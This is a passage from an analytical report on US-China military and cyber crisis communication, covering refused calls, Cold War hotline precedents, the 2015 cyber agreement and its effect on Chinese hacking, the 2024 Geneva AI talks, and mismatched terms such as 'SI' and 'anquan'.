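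On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Austin asked for a call with Wei the same day, and Wei declined. China's defence ministry said on 9 February that it had refused the call because the Americans had used force against what it called a civilian airship and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Diplomats spoke sooner, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken meeting Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, in Munich two weeks after the shoot-down.

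American and Chinese generals did not speak until 21 December 2023, after Biden and Xi had agreed near San Francisco to restore military contact. The defence chiefs spoke on 16 April 2024, almost 17 months after the defence chiefs' meeting in Cambodia. In November 2024, China's new defence minister declined to meet Austin. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called this the first breakdown in a year. Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

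Adding more channels does little about this kind of failure, because one decision by the Chinese leadership can close them all at once. More channels would help if they failed independently. Five lines, each with a 50% chance of being out of order, would then all fail together only about 3% of the time.

### Calls that got through

The best evidence that these channels can work comes from the autumn of 2020. American intelligence reports suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack in the last months of Donald Trump's first term. The press also reported that the Pentagon was considering drone strikes on Chinese-held islands in the South China Sea. The defence secretary, Mark Esper, used military channels to deny this, and China's defence ministry announced the denial on 29 October. The new crisis working group held its first meeting, by video, the same week. On 30 October Milley phoned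 his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that the United States was not about to attack. He called again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol.

Milley was using the crisis channel for its purpose, to correct a false belief about American intentions before anyone acted on it. Li's superiors may not have believed him, and there might have been no clash anyway. The circumstances were also easier than in 1999 or 2001, because nobody had died and Beijing badly wanted to know what Washington intended. A Chinese leader who took Clinton's call in the first days after the Belgrade bombing would have been accepting an apology while crowds were throwing stones at the US embassy.

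### The seat-belt argument

Chinese officials object to crisis rules because they see American patrols by ships and aircraft near China's coast as the cause of the danger, and believe that making those patrols safer will only encourage more of them. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared such rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said that the way to prevent accidents was for foreign forces to stay away, which he summed up as "mind your own business".

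The argument is less odd than it sounds to Americans. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of new car safety rules by driving less carefully. Later research mostly found a much smaller effect, so seat belts in cars do save lives.

Whether the rules make things worse overall depends on how many patrols there are and how likely each is to end in a collision. If the rules cut the danger of each patrol by 40%, the number of patrols would have to rise by two-thirds to bring the total risk back to its original level. By Chinese counts, American reconnaissance flights near China rose from about 260 in 2009 to more than 1,200 in 2014, but that was before the 2014 memoranda could have had any effect. The South China Sea Probing Initiative, a research group in Beijing, estimated about 1,200 flights over that sea in 2021 and about 1,000 in 2023,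 when most military channels were closed. These counts cover different areas, so the earlier and later ones aren't strictly comparable. If the seat-belt argument were right and safer encounters led to more patrols, flights should have jumped after 2014 and dropped sharply after 2022. They don't seem to have done either, and the Pentagon wants the intelligence whether or not the channels are open.

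Some Chinese strategists also think the danger is useful, because an American captain who isn't sure what a Chinese ship will do may keep further away. This could work for years, but it means China accepts a higher chance of another collision like the one near Hainan in 2001.

Refusing contact has also given Beijing some leverage. Reuters reported in May 2023 that the State Department had delayed human rights sanctions and export restrictions after the balloon incident, while it tried to restart talks. If that is accurate, Washington was making concessions to get talks, which gave Beijing a reason to limit them.

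### Who is allowed to answer

Another explanation for Chinese silence is that the person at the other end has no authority to speak. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party through its Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The defence minister mainly handles relations with foreign militaries and does not command troops. In 2021 Austin's staff asked for a call with a vice-chairman of the commission, who ranked above the minister, because they wanted to talk to someone with power over the forces. Beijing insisted that the minister was the proper counterpart, although in a crisis the minister would have had to consult someone with that power.

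The Hainan collision shows how China's internal decision-making can delay crisis talks. The foreign ministry depended on the armed forces for an account of what had happened, and the first version came from a unit that had just lost a pilot and had a strong motive to blame the Americans. Until the leadership had agreed on a position, a diplomat who returned Prueher's calls risked saying the wrong thing. The balloon may be a similar case. Biden said in June 2023 that Xi had been upset because he hadn't known where the balloon was. If so, for a day or two nobody in Beijing could have given Austin a reliable answer.

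Purges of Chinese military leaders make it harder to know whom to call. Li Shangfu lost his post as defense minister in October 2023, after seven months. Liu Zhenli, the general who represented China on the December 2023 call, came under investigation in January 2026.

Centralised authority can reasonably explain a delay of 12 hours, but not one of 17 months. The long silences look like policy, because Jiang could talk to Yeltsin within three days of the Belgrade bombing, and in 2023 the defence ministry gave a political reason for refusing Austin's call.

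### The American case for constant contact

China tends to treat military talks as following from a good relationship, while American officials say they need them most when relations are bad. "Dialogue is not a reward," Austin said at the same Singapore conference. "It is a necessity." Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, applied this argument to newer technology on a visit to Beijing in September 2025. He said AI, drones, cyber operations and space systems were changing so fast that either side could easily misunderstand what the other could do, Dawn reported. This is a good argument for regular meetings but a weaker one for a hotline.

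The Pentagon's main evidence is its count of risky Chinese manoeuvres against American aircraft, which exceeded 180 in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. American officers reported far fewer after Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contact in November 2023.

This improvement is more likely to have come from Xi wanting calmer relations, and the air force learning of this, than from the talks. The 2014 rules had been in force in both the bad years and the better ones, and MMCA officers did not meet again until April 2024. ChinaFile's *The Future of China-U.S. Military Relations* (2019) noted that events in late 2018 had shown how easily a fairly stable military relationship could deteriorate. In September 2018, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur in the South China Sea, even though the rules and the telephone link were both in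 place.

Washington has not always followed its own advice to keep military channels open. After the Hainan collision, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cut military contacts with China and had his office review them case by case. In 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise in the Pacific. A Chinese officer could reasonably conclude that the United States, like China, uses military contact as a reward.

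### What Washington and Moscow did differently

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one long message from Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach John F. Kennedy. The two governments opened a hotline the following August. It used a pair of teleprinters to send written text because the designers worried that leaders would misunderstand each other in a hurried conversation through interpreters. Operators staffed it day and night and tested it every hour.

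The Washington-Moscow hotline was first used seriously in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages. In one, Johnson explained that American aircraft leaving a carrier in the Mediterranean were going to help the USS Liberty, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Soviet crews were watching the carrier and could have drawn a much worse conclusion.

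A teleprinter delivers a message whether or not the recipient is willing to talk. Kosygin could read Johnson's messages without accepting a call, and nobody could have accused him of giving in by doing so. A written line might have suited Jiang in 1999 or Wei in 2023 better than a telephone. They could still have declined to reply, but they would at least have received a short explanation of what American forces were doing.

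The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement covered routine encounters between American and Soviet warships, which had been shadowing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. The agreement barred them from aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks and from shining searchlights at the bridge. Each navy was to give three to five days' notice of exercises that endangered shipping. Complaints went through naval attachés, and admirals met every year to review them. These meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much other contact stopped. Incidents became less frequent, although in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

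The 1998 agreement with China copied the annual meetings but left out the rules, which the memoranda added in 2014. A bigger difference is that both Cold War navies patrolled close to the other's coast, so both had captains whom rules would protect. For most of the past three decades, the United States did nearly all the patrolling. This is changing, as Chinese warships now appear off Alaska and Chinese spy ships follow American exercises near Hawaii. China's navy may start to find rules more useful as it spends more time near American coasts.

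Of all the American arrangements with Moscow, the cyber measures that Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed in June 2013 come closest to what a digital crisis would need. They had three parts:

- The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software.
- Each government could send formal questions about a cyber incident through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, an office that had handled arms control messages around the clock since the 1980s.
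- A secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the Obama administration used the second of these channels to warn Moscow about hacking. The Russian reply revealed nothing and asked for more information. American officials saw no major attack on voting systems on election day, but nobody has shown that the message was the reason, and Russia had already leaked most of the emails it had stolen. The channel delivered the warning, but it could do little about a government that was acting deliberately.

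### The memorandum promised in September 2026

Xi and Trump agreed in Washington in September 2026 on a new memorandum for the two militaries, covering crisis communication and prevention. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), says they will conclude it "as soon as possible". ABC News described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details, and neither government has published a draft of the memorandum.

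The working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to the Pentagon's account, carried in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the two sides discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. The Pentagon calls these talks annual, but the Chinese defence ministry counts this as only the fourth meeting in six years. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, and Wang Wei, a Chinese senior colonel, led the delegations, and officials at that level can draft a memorandum but cannot settle a crisis.

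The MMCA is functioning better. Officers met in Hawaii in May and again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, when they reviewed a year of encounters under the 2014 rules, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). They also discussed topics for 2027, so both sides expect the talks to continue. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) adds that the head of China's Eastern Theater Command, which would run any operation against Taiwan, led a delegation to a conference of defence chiefs in Canada around the start of September. The delegation met separately there with several countries, including the United States.

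There is no public sign that anyone had signed the memorandum by early December. The Shenzhen summit on 19 November was the obvious occasion, but Xinhua's account of the meeting between Xi and Trump mentions an action plan for the relationship and not the memorandum. In a joint statement the same day, the two presidents and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but didn't mention hotlines (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). A week later, a reporter asked the Chinese defence ministry whether the US defence secretary would be welcome in China. The ministry said the two militaries were keeping up regular dialogue but didn't say whether the secretary would be welcome (China's Ministry of National Defense, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录*, 2026).

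American officials complained for two decades about unanswered calls, but this time the delay may be on the American side. The Russian magazine Profil, citing the South China Morning Post, reported on 15 November that disagreements inside the Trump administration were slowing the talks. That account is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources. It is consistent with a Global Times report that Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms at his meeting with Trump and Putin in Shenzhen.

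### Cyber and AI events

None of the military channels was built for a digital crisis. The MMCA and the 2014 rules cover encounters at sea or in the air. Public accounts of the two November meetings mention neither cyber operations nor AI. The September text lists the new channel for AI incidents separately from the military memorandum, with no explanation of how the two would connect.

The existing rules would still cover some incidents involving AI. If an autonomous boat approached a destroyer, the destroyer's captain would ask its intentions by radio, as the rules suggest. The rules assume that someone on the other vessel can understand the question and change course. An operator hundreds of miles away might be able to do that if the link held, but unsupervised software might not. The 2014 memorandum also leaves out the coast guard ships and fishing militia that China uses in disputed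 waters, because it is between the two defence ministries.

The two governments can use the leaders' line and the Defense Telephone Link to discuss anything, including malicious code. But the Ministry of State Security and its contractors carry out much of Chinese hacking, and the defence ministry does not control them. If an American general called to ask about intruders in a port's network, the Chinese officer who answered would first have to ask another ministry whether the intruders were China's, and that ministry might choose not to tell him.

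## Cyber and AI talks from 2013 to 2025

The Ministry of State Security once took part in official talks with Washington about hacking, through a dialogue on cybercrime that Xi and Barack Obama set up in September 2015. The dialogue, which had its own hotline, was one of the four main official forums on cyber operations or AI that the two governments opened between 2013 and 2024. None lasted long.

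| Forum | Met | Who led it | Main result | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Working Group | From July 2013 | Senior civilian and military officials | A promise to keep discussing rules | China suspended it in May 2014 |
| High-level dialogue on cybercrime | December 2015, June and December 2016 | US Justice and Homeland Security departments, China's Ministry of Public Security | A hotline and cooperation on cases | The Trump administration replaced it |
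| Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue | October 2017 | The same departments | Both sides repeated the 2015 promises | No known second round |
| Intergovernmental dialogue on AI | May 2024 | White House and State Department, China's foreign ministry | An exchange of views | No second round under Biden |

### The Cyber Working Group

US Secretary of State John Kerry announced a US-China working group on cybersecurity in April 2013, and it first met in Washington that July. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013), the officials discussed espionage, stolen intellectual property and rules for how states should behave in cyberspace. The Americans mainly wanted Chinese hackers to stop stealing from private companies. Beijing could respond by pointing to American spying, because Edward Snowden had begun leaking documents about it a month before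 the meeting.

The talks mattered much more to Washington than to Beijing. Harold, Libicki and Cevallos interviewed Chinese officials, officers and scholars in May 2015 for the RAND report *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (2016). One interviewee thought cyberspace was among Washington's top five concerns about the relationship and probably outside Beijing's top ten. Almost none of the interviewees could name anything specific that China wanted in return for ending commercial hacking. They mostly saw the talks as a way to calm the Americans down.

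That made it easy for Beijing to give up the working group. On 19 May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies and a trade union. China suspended the group at once, citing American "lack of sincerity", according to Shine's *China rejects US cyber-espionage claims*. By late June Washington was asking to restart it (Pennington, 2014, *U.S. seeks resumption of cyber talks with China*). Cooperation on cybercrime cases had also stopped. A senior US official quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China cyber crime cooperation stalls after US hacking charges* had seen no decline in Chinese hacking.

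The people Harold and colleagues interviewed a year later were still angry about the charges, and most insisted that formal talks could not resume until Washington dropped them. But some suggested that the two governments could set up a new forum under a different name, so that Beijing would not have to back down. The governments did roughly that four months later.

### The 2015 agreement and its hotline

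In the summer of 2015, news reports suggested that Obama was about to sanction Chinese state companies and senior officials over stolen trade secrets. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit to Washington. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate, according to Segal and Laskai in *A New Old Threat*.

According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the presidents promised that neither government would steal intellectual property through hacking, or "knowingly support" such theft, to give its companies an advantage. Each would respond promptly when the other asked for help with a hacking case. A separate group of senior experts would discuss rules for how states should behave in cyberspace. Ministers would meet by the end of the year and twice a year after that, and a hotline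 would handle problems with requests for help.

An American official could therefore use the hotline to complain that Chinese police were ignoring a request about a stolen database, but it was not designed for a military crisis. It also took 15 months to open. The US Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) records that ministers at the first meeting agreed only to work out how the hotline would operate. The department's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) reports that they settled the procedures in June 2016 and planned a test before September. Its *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) announces the launch that December and says both sides decided to "continue to use the hotline", but gives no example of a call.

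The dialogue produced some practical work. Officials held a joint exercise in April 2016, kept a status report on open cases and planned to exchange samples of malicious software. China also reportedly arrested several hackers at American request shortly before Xi's visit. But the list of participants in December 2015 includes neither the Pentagon nor the Chinese armed forces, although the dispute had begun with charges against Chinese army officers.

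The commitment to keep meeting weakened. In 2015 the presidents promised two meetings a year, but by December 2016 the ministers were recommending one. Donald Trump took office in January 2017, and in April he and Xi agreed to replace the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity. The new dialogue met that October and covered deportations, drugs and fugitives as well as cybercrime. The ministers reaffirmed the 2015 promises and the hotline, according to the US Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017). They set no date for another meeting, saying only that they hoped to make enough progress to "make possible" one in 2018. There is no public record that it took place, and American tariffs on Chinese goods began that July.

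### Whether the promise changed Chinese hacking

The 2015 promise is the best available test of whether a shared rule can change how either country behaves in cyberspace, because it banned a specific activity that outsiders were already trying to count.

*Redline Drawn* (June 2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, covers 72 groups that the company suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. FireEye found 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. Segal and Laskai use its data to show that the number of break-ins fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

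The decline is hard to credit to the agreement between Obama and Xi because it began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. There was a further drop just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

American pressure fits the dates better. Washington charged the five officers in May 2014, created new sanctions powers in April 2015 and signaled that summer that it might use them. If pressure was the main cause, the criminal charges that ended the working group did more to reduce hacking than the group itself had. The charges may have taken time to work, since the US official quoted in 2014 had seen no change by then.

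Xi also had his own reasons to rein in China's hackers. He was running an anti-corruption campaign, and some army hackers had been using state resources for private work. Some of the groups that attacked American companies were attacking Chinese ones too, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*. On 31 December 2015 Xi put the army's cyber units under a new command, the Strategic Support Force. The change came too late to have started the decline but may have kept it going. Harold and colleagues suggest that the promise to Obama may have given Beijing more authority to discipline freelance hackers.

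The decline could also be partly an illusion. Segal and Laskai think Beijing may have moved commercial espionage from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to catch. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so its figures depend on both the true number and the share it found. A fall from 60 to 10 could mean five-sixths fewer break-ins or, in an extreme case, 100 break-ins both times, of which FireEye found 60% at first and 10% later. If the ministry did take over the work, one of the agencies responsible for answering American complaints was also doing the hacking.

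Some evidence, though from only one group, suggests that hackers really did change their targets. A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky said in 2016 that a group called Mirage seemed to have stopped attacking the American energy sector and moved on to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and former Soviet republics, according to Gadgets 360's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016). Since researchers could still detect Mirage in Russia, it had probably not just become better at hiding in America.

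Commercial break-ins also continued on a smaller scale. FireEye saw 13 groups get into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One of them collected files about navigation software from an American technology company. This would have broken the promise if the hackers were working for a Chinese competitor, but probably not if the files were for the army. The victim could not have known which, since a competitor and the army both have uses for navigation software. Either government could also use the word "knowingly" to deny responsibility for a contractor, and the presidents had appointed nobody to settle disputes.

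By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise in the 2015 agreement on espionage, but they didn't agree on how badly. The US trade representative made the accusation that spring in a report that helped justify tariffs. In July the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" the matter, according to Mitchell (2018), *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. In November the trade representative's office said that the theft had become more frequent and sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*.

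Asked the same month whether China was violating the agreement, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said "We think they are" but added that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. He and the trade office may both have been right, since hacking could have been rising during 2018 and still been well below its 2015 level. His remark about the drop deserves some weight because it weakened his own accusation.

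The promise probably reinforced a real but temporary decline that American pressure and Xi's reforms had already started. Once the trade war began, as Segal and Laskai point out, Beijing may have decided it had little to gain from keeping the promise. The episode is weak evidence that a shared rule can restrain either country by itself, and conditions in 2015 were unusually good. Washington was threatening sanctions, Xi wanted a successful visit, and the rule banned something the United States said it didn't do.

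The 2015 promise didn't cover pre-positioning, which would be much harder to ban. Before the agreement, Harold and colleagues asked Chinese interviewees about a mutual ban on attacking or spying on critical infrastructure. Many liked the idea. Their main objection was that the United States could catch China cheating, while China didn't think it could catch the United States.

### The Geneva talks on AI

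Meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on the National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. Their Chinese counterpart was Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

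The Americans wanted to discuss safety and to complain about China's misuse of AI, though they did not publicly define "misuse." The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) also describes open lines of communication as part of managing competition responsibly.

According to China-US Focus, China wanted to discuss American technology restrictions, and its representatives tried to get them reversed. The Chinese statement, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), adds that the United Nations should lead in governing AI. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China also hoped to gain insight and influence from such talks and to look like a responsible power.

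Some Americans also see such talks as a source of information. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that talking to China about AI helped Washington see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She was arguing for new talks, but if both governments attend mainly to learn about each other, both have reason to say very little.

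The two delegations were poorly matched, with the Americans sending specialists in technology and national security while a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States led China's team. A separate Geopolitechs commentary took this as a sign that AI safety was a secondary concern for Beijing. That may be too harsh, since China also sent people from its science ministry, its internet regulator and three other bodies. Neither government listed anyone from its armed forces, so the delegates could say little about military AI.

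Neither government has said publicly why there was no second round of AI talks under Biden. They had not given up on the idea by August 2024, when Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, visited Beijing and China's foreign ministry spoke of holding another round at a suitable time. Biden and Xi met in November, after the US election, and issued a brief statement on human control of nuclear weapons, but they didn't announce a date for more AI talks. In December Washington tightened its chip controls again.

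The most likely explanation is that neither side had gained enough from Geneva to make a second meeting urgent. China had won no relief from the restrictions, and the Americans had only a short list of general statements. By autumn, Chinese officials also had good reason to wait and see who would win the US presidency. The new Trump administration held no AI dialogue with China in 2025.

### Unofficial dialogues

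Private experts kept talking during several of these gaps. In 2009 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and CICIR, a Chinese government think tank, began Track 2 talks on cyberspace. They had held nine sessions by February 2015. More and more officials joined, so Harold and colleagues consider the later sessions closer to Track 1.5.

These talks may have corrected at least one mistake. The Chinese participants at first suspected that Cyber Storm, a series of American cyber defense exercises, was preparation for a cyberwar the United States meant to start. They later dropped this suspicion, though not necessarily because of the talks. On most other subjects, each side still held roughly the same positions after six years.

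The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began the main Track 2 talks on military AI in October 2019. John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the early rounds. The participants discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack. People with careers like these can usually get officials to listen, and China's government is unlikely to have let Fu take part if it had objected.

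The International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly for scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first one in Britain in October 2023, and later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including a ban on copying or improving themselves without human approval. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva two months later, but neither government's account of that meeting mentions red lines.

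The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also held two confidential meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023.

Participants in such talks sometimes claim considerable influence. An expert quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) in an article about a Track 2 meeting in Thailand said "with some degree of confidence" that AI would probably not have been among the results of the November 2023 summit without such dialogues. The expert argued that the subject was so complicated that somebody had to prepare officials for it. This is plausible, but Biden and Xi might well have discussed AI anyway, since ChatGPT had been out for about a year and both governments had signed a declaration on AI risks in Britain two weeks before the summit.

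Public evidence shows that officials attended some of these meetings and that governments later took up some of the same subjects. For example, experts had been discussing AI and nuclear command for years before the 2024 nuclear statement. Better evidence of influence would be an official's account of changing a proposal after a meeting, or a draft text that moved from an unofficial group into an official one. Neither is publicly known for these talks. The workaround that Chinese interviewees suggested to RAND in 2015 comes fairly close, because the governments adopted something very similar. But some of those interviewees worked for government agencies, so they may have been describing an existing plan.

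### Why the talks lapsed

The most visible reason the talks faltered was their linkage to other disputes. China ended the working group over criminal charges, the 2017 dialogue lapsed as the trade war began, and chip controls strained the Geneva talks. RSIS (2024), a Singapore research institute, argued that the two governments could not fully separate AI talks from the rest of the relationship. But linkage also produced the 2015 agreement, which Beijing might never have offered without the threat of sanctions and a state visit to protect. A forum kept separate from other disputes might last longer but achieve less.

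A second difficulty was getting the right agencies into the talks. The 2013 group included military officers, but police and prosecutors ran the cybercrime dialogue that replaced it. That suited cases of theft but left out the people who would fight a cyberwar. The American military seems to have wanted more contact with its Chinese counterpart, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*. When Americans asked whether Chinese military articles about misperception and miscalculation reflected official thinking, they were told to stick to official documents such as the defence white paper, which gives no guidance on those problems.

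Neither government has a single body that understands AI models, has authority over national security and can negotiate. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats this as a practical obstacle, separate from mistrust or a lack of political will. Diplomats who hear a worrying claim about a model can't judge it on the spot, and the engineers who can have no power to promise anything.

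New American presidents also tend to replace their predecessors' forums. In 2017 Trump kept the substance of Obama's cyber agreement but moved it into his own forum, which met only once. The two governments then held no dedicated official dialogue on cyber operations or AI until they met in Geneva more than six and a half years later. Xi was in power throughout, so the same Chinese leadership had to decide each time whether a new American arrangement was worth the effort.

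None of these forums had a binding requirement to keep meeting. The American and Soviet navies held their yearly reviews even through bad periods, partly because both needed them. A written requirement alone would not have been enough to keep the talks going, since China cancelled scheduled maritime talks in 2022, but it would at least have forced one side to cancel. No further meeting was scheduled after Geneva, so the AI talks could end without either government deciding to end them.

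## The shortage of shared definitions and rules

Even if the Geneva talks had continued, the delegates would have had few agreed terms or rules to work with. A full set of rules between rivals defines the important words, sets thresholds, names the acts that both sides give up, and lets each side check on the other. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, did all of this. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. It counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many the bomber could carry. That definition was unrealistic, but both sides could count bombers, so they got the same answer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*), and it never covered China.

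The United States and China have nothing as complete.

| Subject | Common terms | Threshold | Acts ruled out | Ways to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships and aircraft that meet (2014 memorandum) | Mostly | "Safe distance", left to crews | Mock attacks | Crews can see each other, and officers hold review meetings |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure (2015 UN norms) | Some | None | Intentional damage that breaks international law | None |
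| AI and nuclear weapons (2024 statement) | "Human control" undefined | Any nuclear use | Leaving the decision to a machine | None |
| AI in other military operations (2026 understanding) | None | "Major" operations, in the American account only | Launching them with no human involved, in the American account only | None |

The table has no row for pre-positioning or for hacking nuclear command networks, because the two governments have no known agreement on either.

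### Two meanings of strategic stability

In American arms control, strategic stability is a condition in which neither side has reason to strike first or race to build more weapons. Xi gave the phrase a much wider meaning when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he defined "constructive strategic stability" as cooperation "as the mainstay", competition "within proper limits", "manageable differences" and "expectable peace", a definition that doesn't mention weapons. Foreign Minister Wang Yi also linked the phrase to respect for China's "core interests", according to Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*.

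The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which is mostly about trade, adopted the phrase. Liu points out that it omits Taiwan. Trump told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi and got a very positive response, but Davenport found that Wang's account of the visit doesn't mention nuclear arms control.

Chinese experts also disagree among themselves about what "strategic stability" means. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese arms control specialist, describes two schools. One, which has wide influence among foreign policy practitioners, treats strategic stability as the overall state of relations between countries, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. The other, made up of technical experts and some military scholars, uses the phrase much as Americans do. Members of this second school take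 part in various nuclear dialogues, and an American who meets them there could easily conclude that the two governments mean the same thing.

The wider meaning of stability has already affected policy. According to Zhao (2024), Chinese officials signalled in 2024 that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. That July, China ended talks on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. This decision is consistent if stability means the whole relationship and the arms sales had already damaged it. To an American arms controller, it looks self-defeating because such talks matter most when relations are bad.

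In a crisis, the phrase could mislead in either direction. If Washington approved a large arms package for Taiwan and Beijing announced that the United States had destroyed strategic stability, Chinese diplomats might mean that a political bargain was over. An American officer who learned the phrase from nuclear textbooks might take it as a hint about missiles and start watching China's launchers more closely. Nye argues in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference* that the phrase assigns blame in advance, because Beijing can present any new tariff, export control or arms sale as a breach. That may overstate what the phrase adds, since Beijing complained about all three long before May 2026. But China's commerce ministry did say that the November chip rule departed from what the presidents had agreed.

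The addition of the word "respect" may cause trouble later. In May the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", but by September both governments' texts read "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Beijing includes its core interests among the things that deserve respect, so Chinese officials could see the change as a concession on Taiwan that the American drafters probably didn't intend.

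### AI, super intelligence and anquan

The two governments differ on whether they agreed to rename the technology. After the September summit, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump's reason was that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Asked about this on 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China respected the American wording and that all sides could keep discussing the matter, but didn't say China would use it, according to remarks carried on PLA Daily's website. The American text sets up an "SI Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text in Xinhua has an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". In Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi speaks of artificial intelligence and Trump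 of super intelligence.

A Chinese officer who hears that humans must take part in decisions "that SI makes" might take SI in its older sense, superintelligence, and think the promise covers only future machines, not today's targeting software. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Trump also said he opposed strong regulation meant to control SI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He was probably talking about rules for American companies, but to someone who takes SI to mean superintelligence, he sounds as if he is refusing to control machines smarter than people. A sentence in the next joint document stating that SI and AI mean the same thing would remove most of this risk.

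The Chinese word *anquan* is a harder problem because it means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attackers). When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, to stress crime and national security, a Chinese translator could have kept the same name. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI *anquan* risks. Xinhua's English version uses "safety risks", but "security risks" would have been just as accurate.

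If a Chinese official warned Washington of an AI *anquan* incident at a laboratory, the interpreter could translate the word as either "safety" or "security". The Americans would take "safety incident" to mean an accident. "Security incident" would suggest a break-in, and they might wonder whether Beijing was about to accuse them of it. They would need to know whether the incident was deliberate. Good interpreters usually get the sense from the context, and a Chinese speaker can add a word for "accident" or "attack". In the first hour, though, the official may not know which it was, and the ambiguous word would then accurately reflect what the official knows.

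### Cybersecurity and information security

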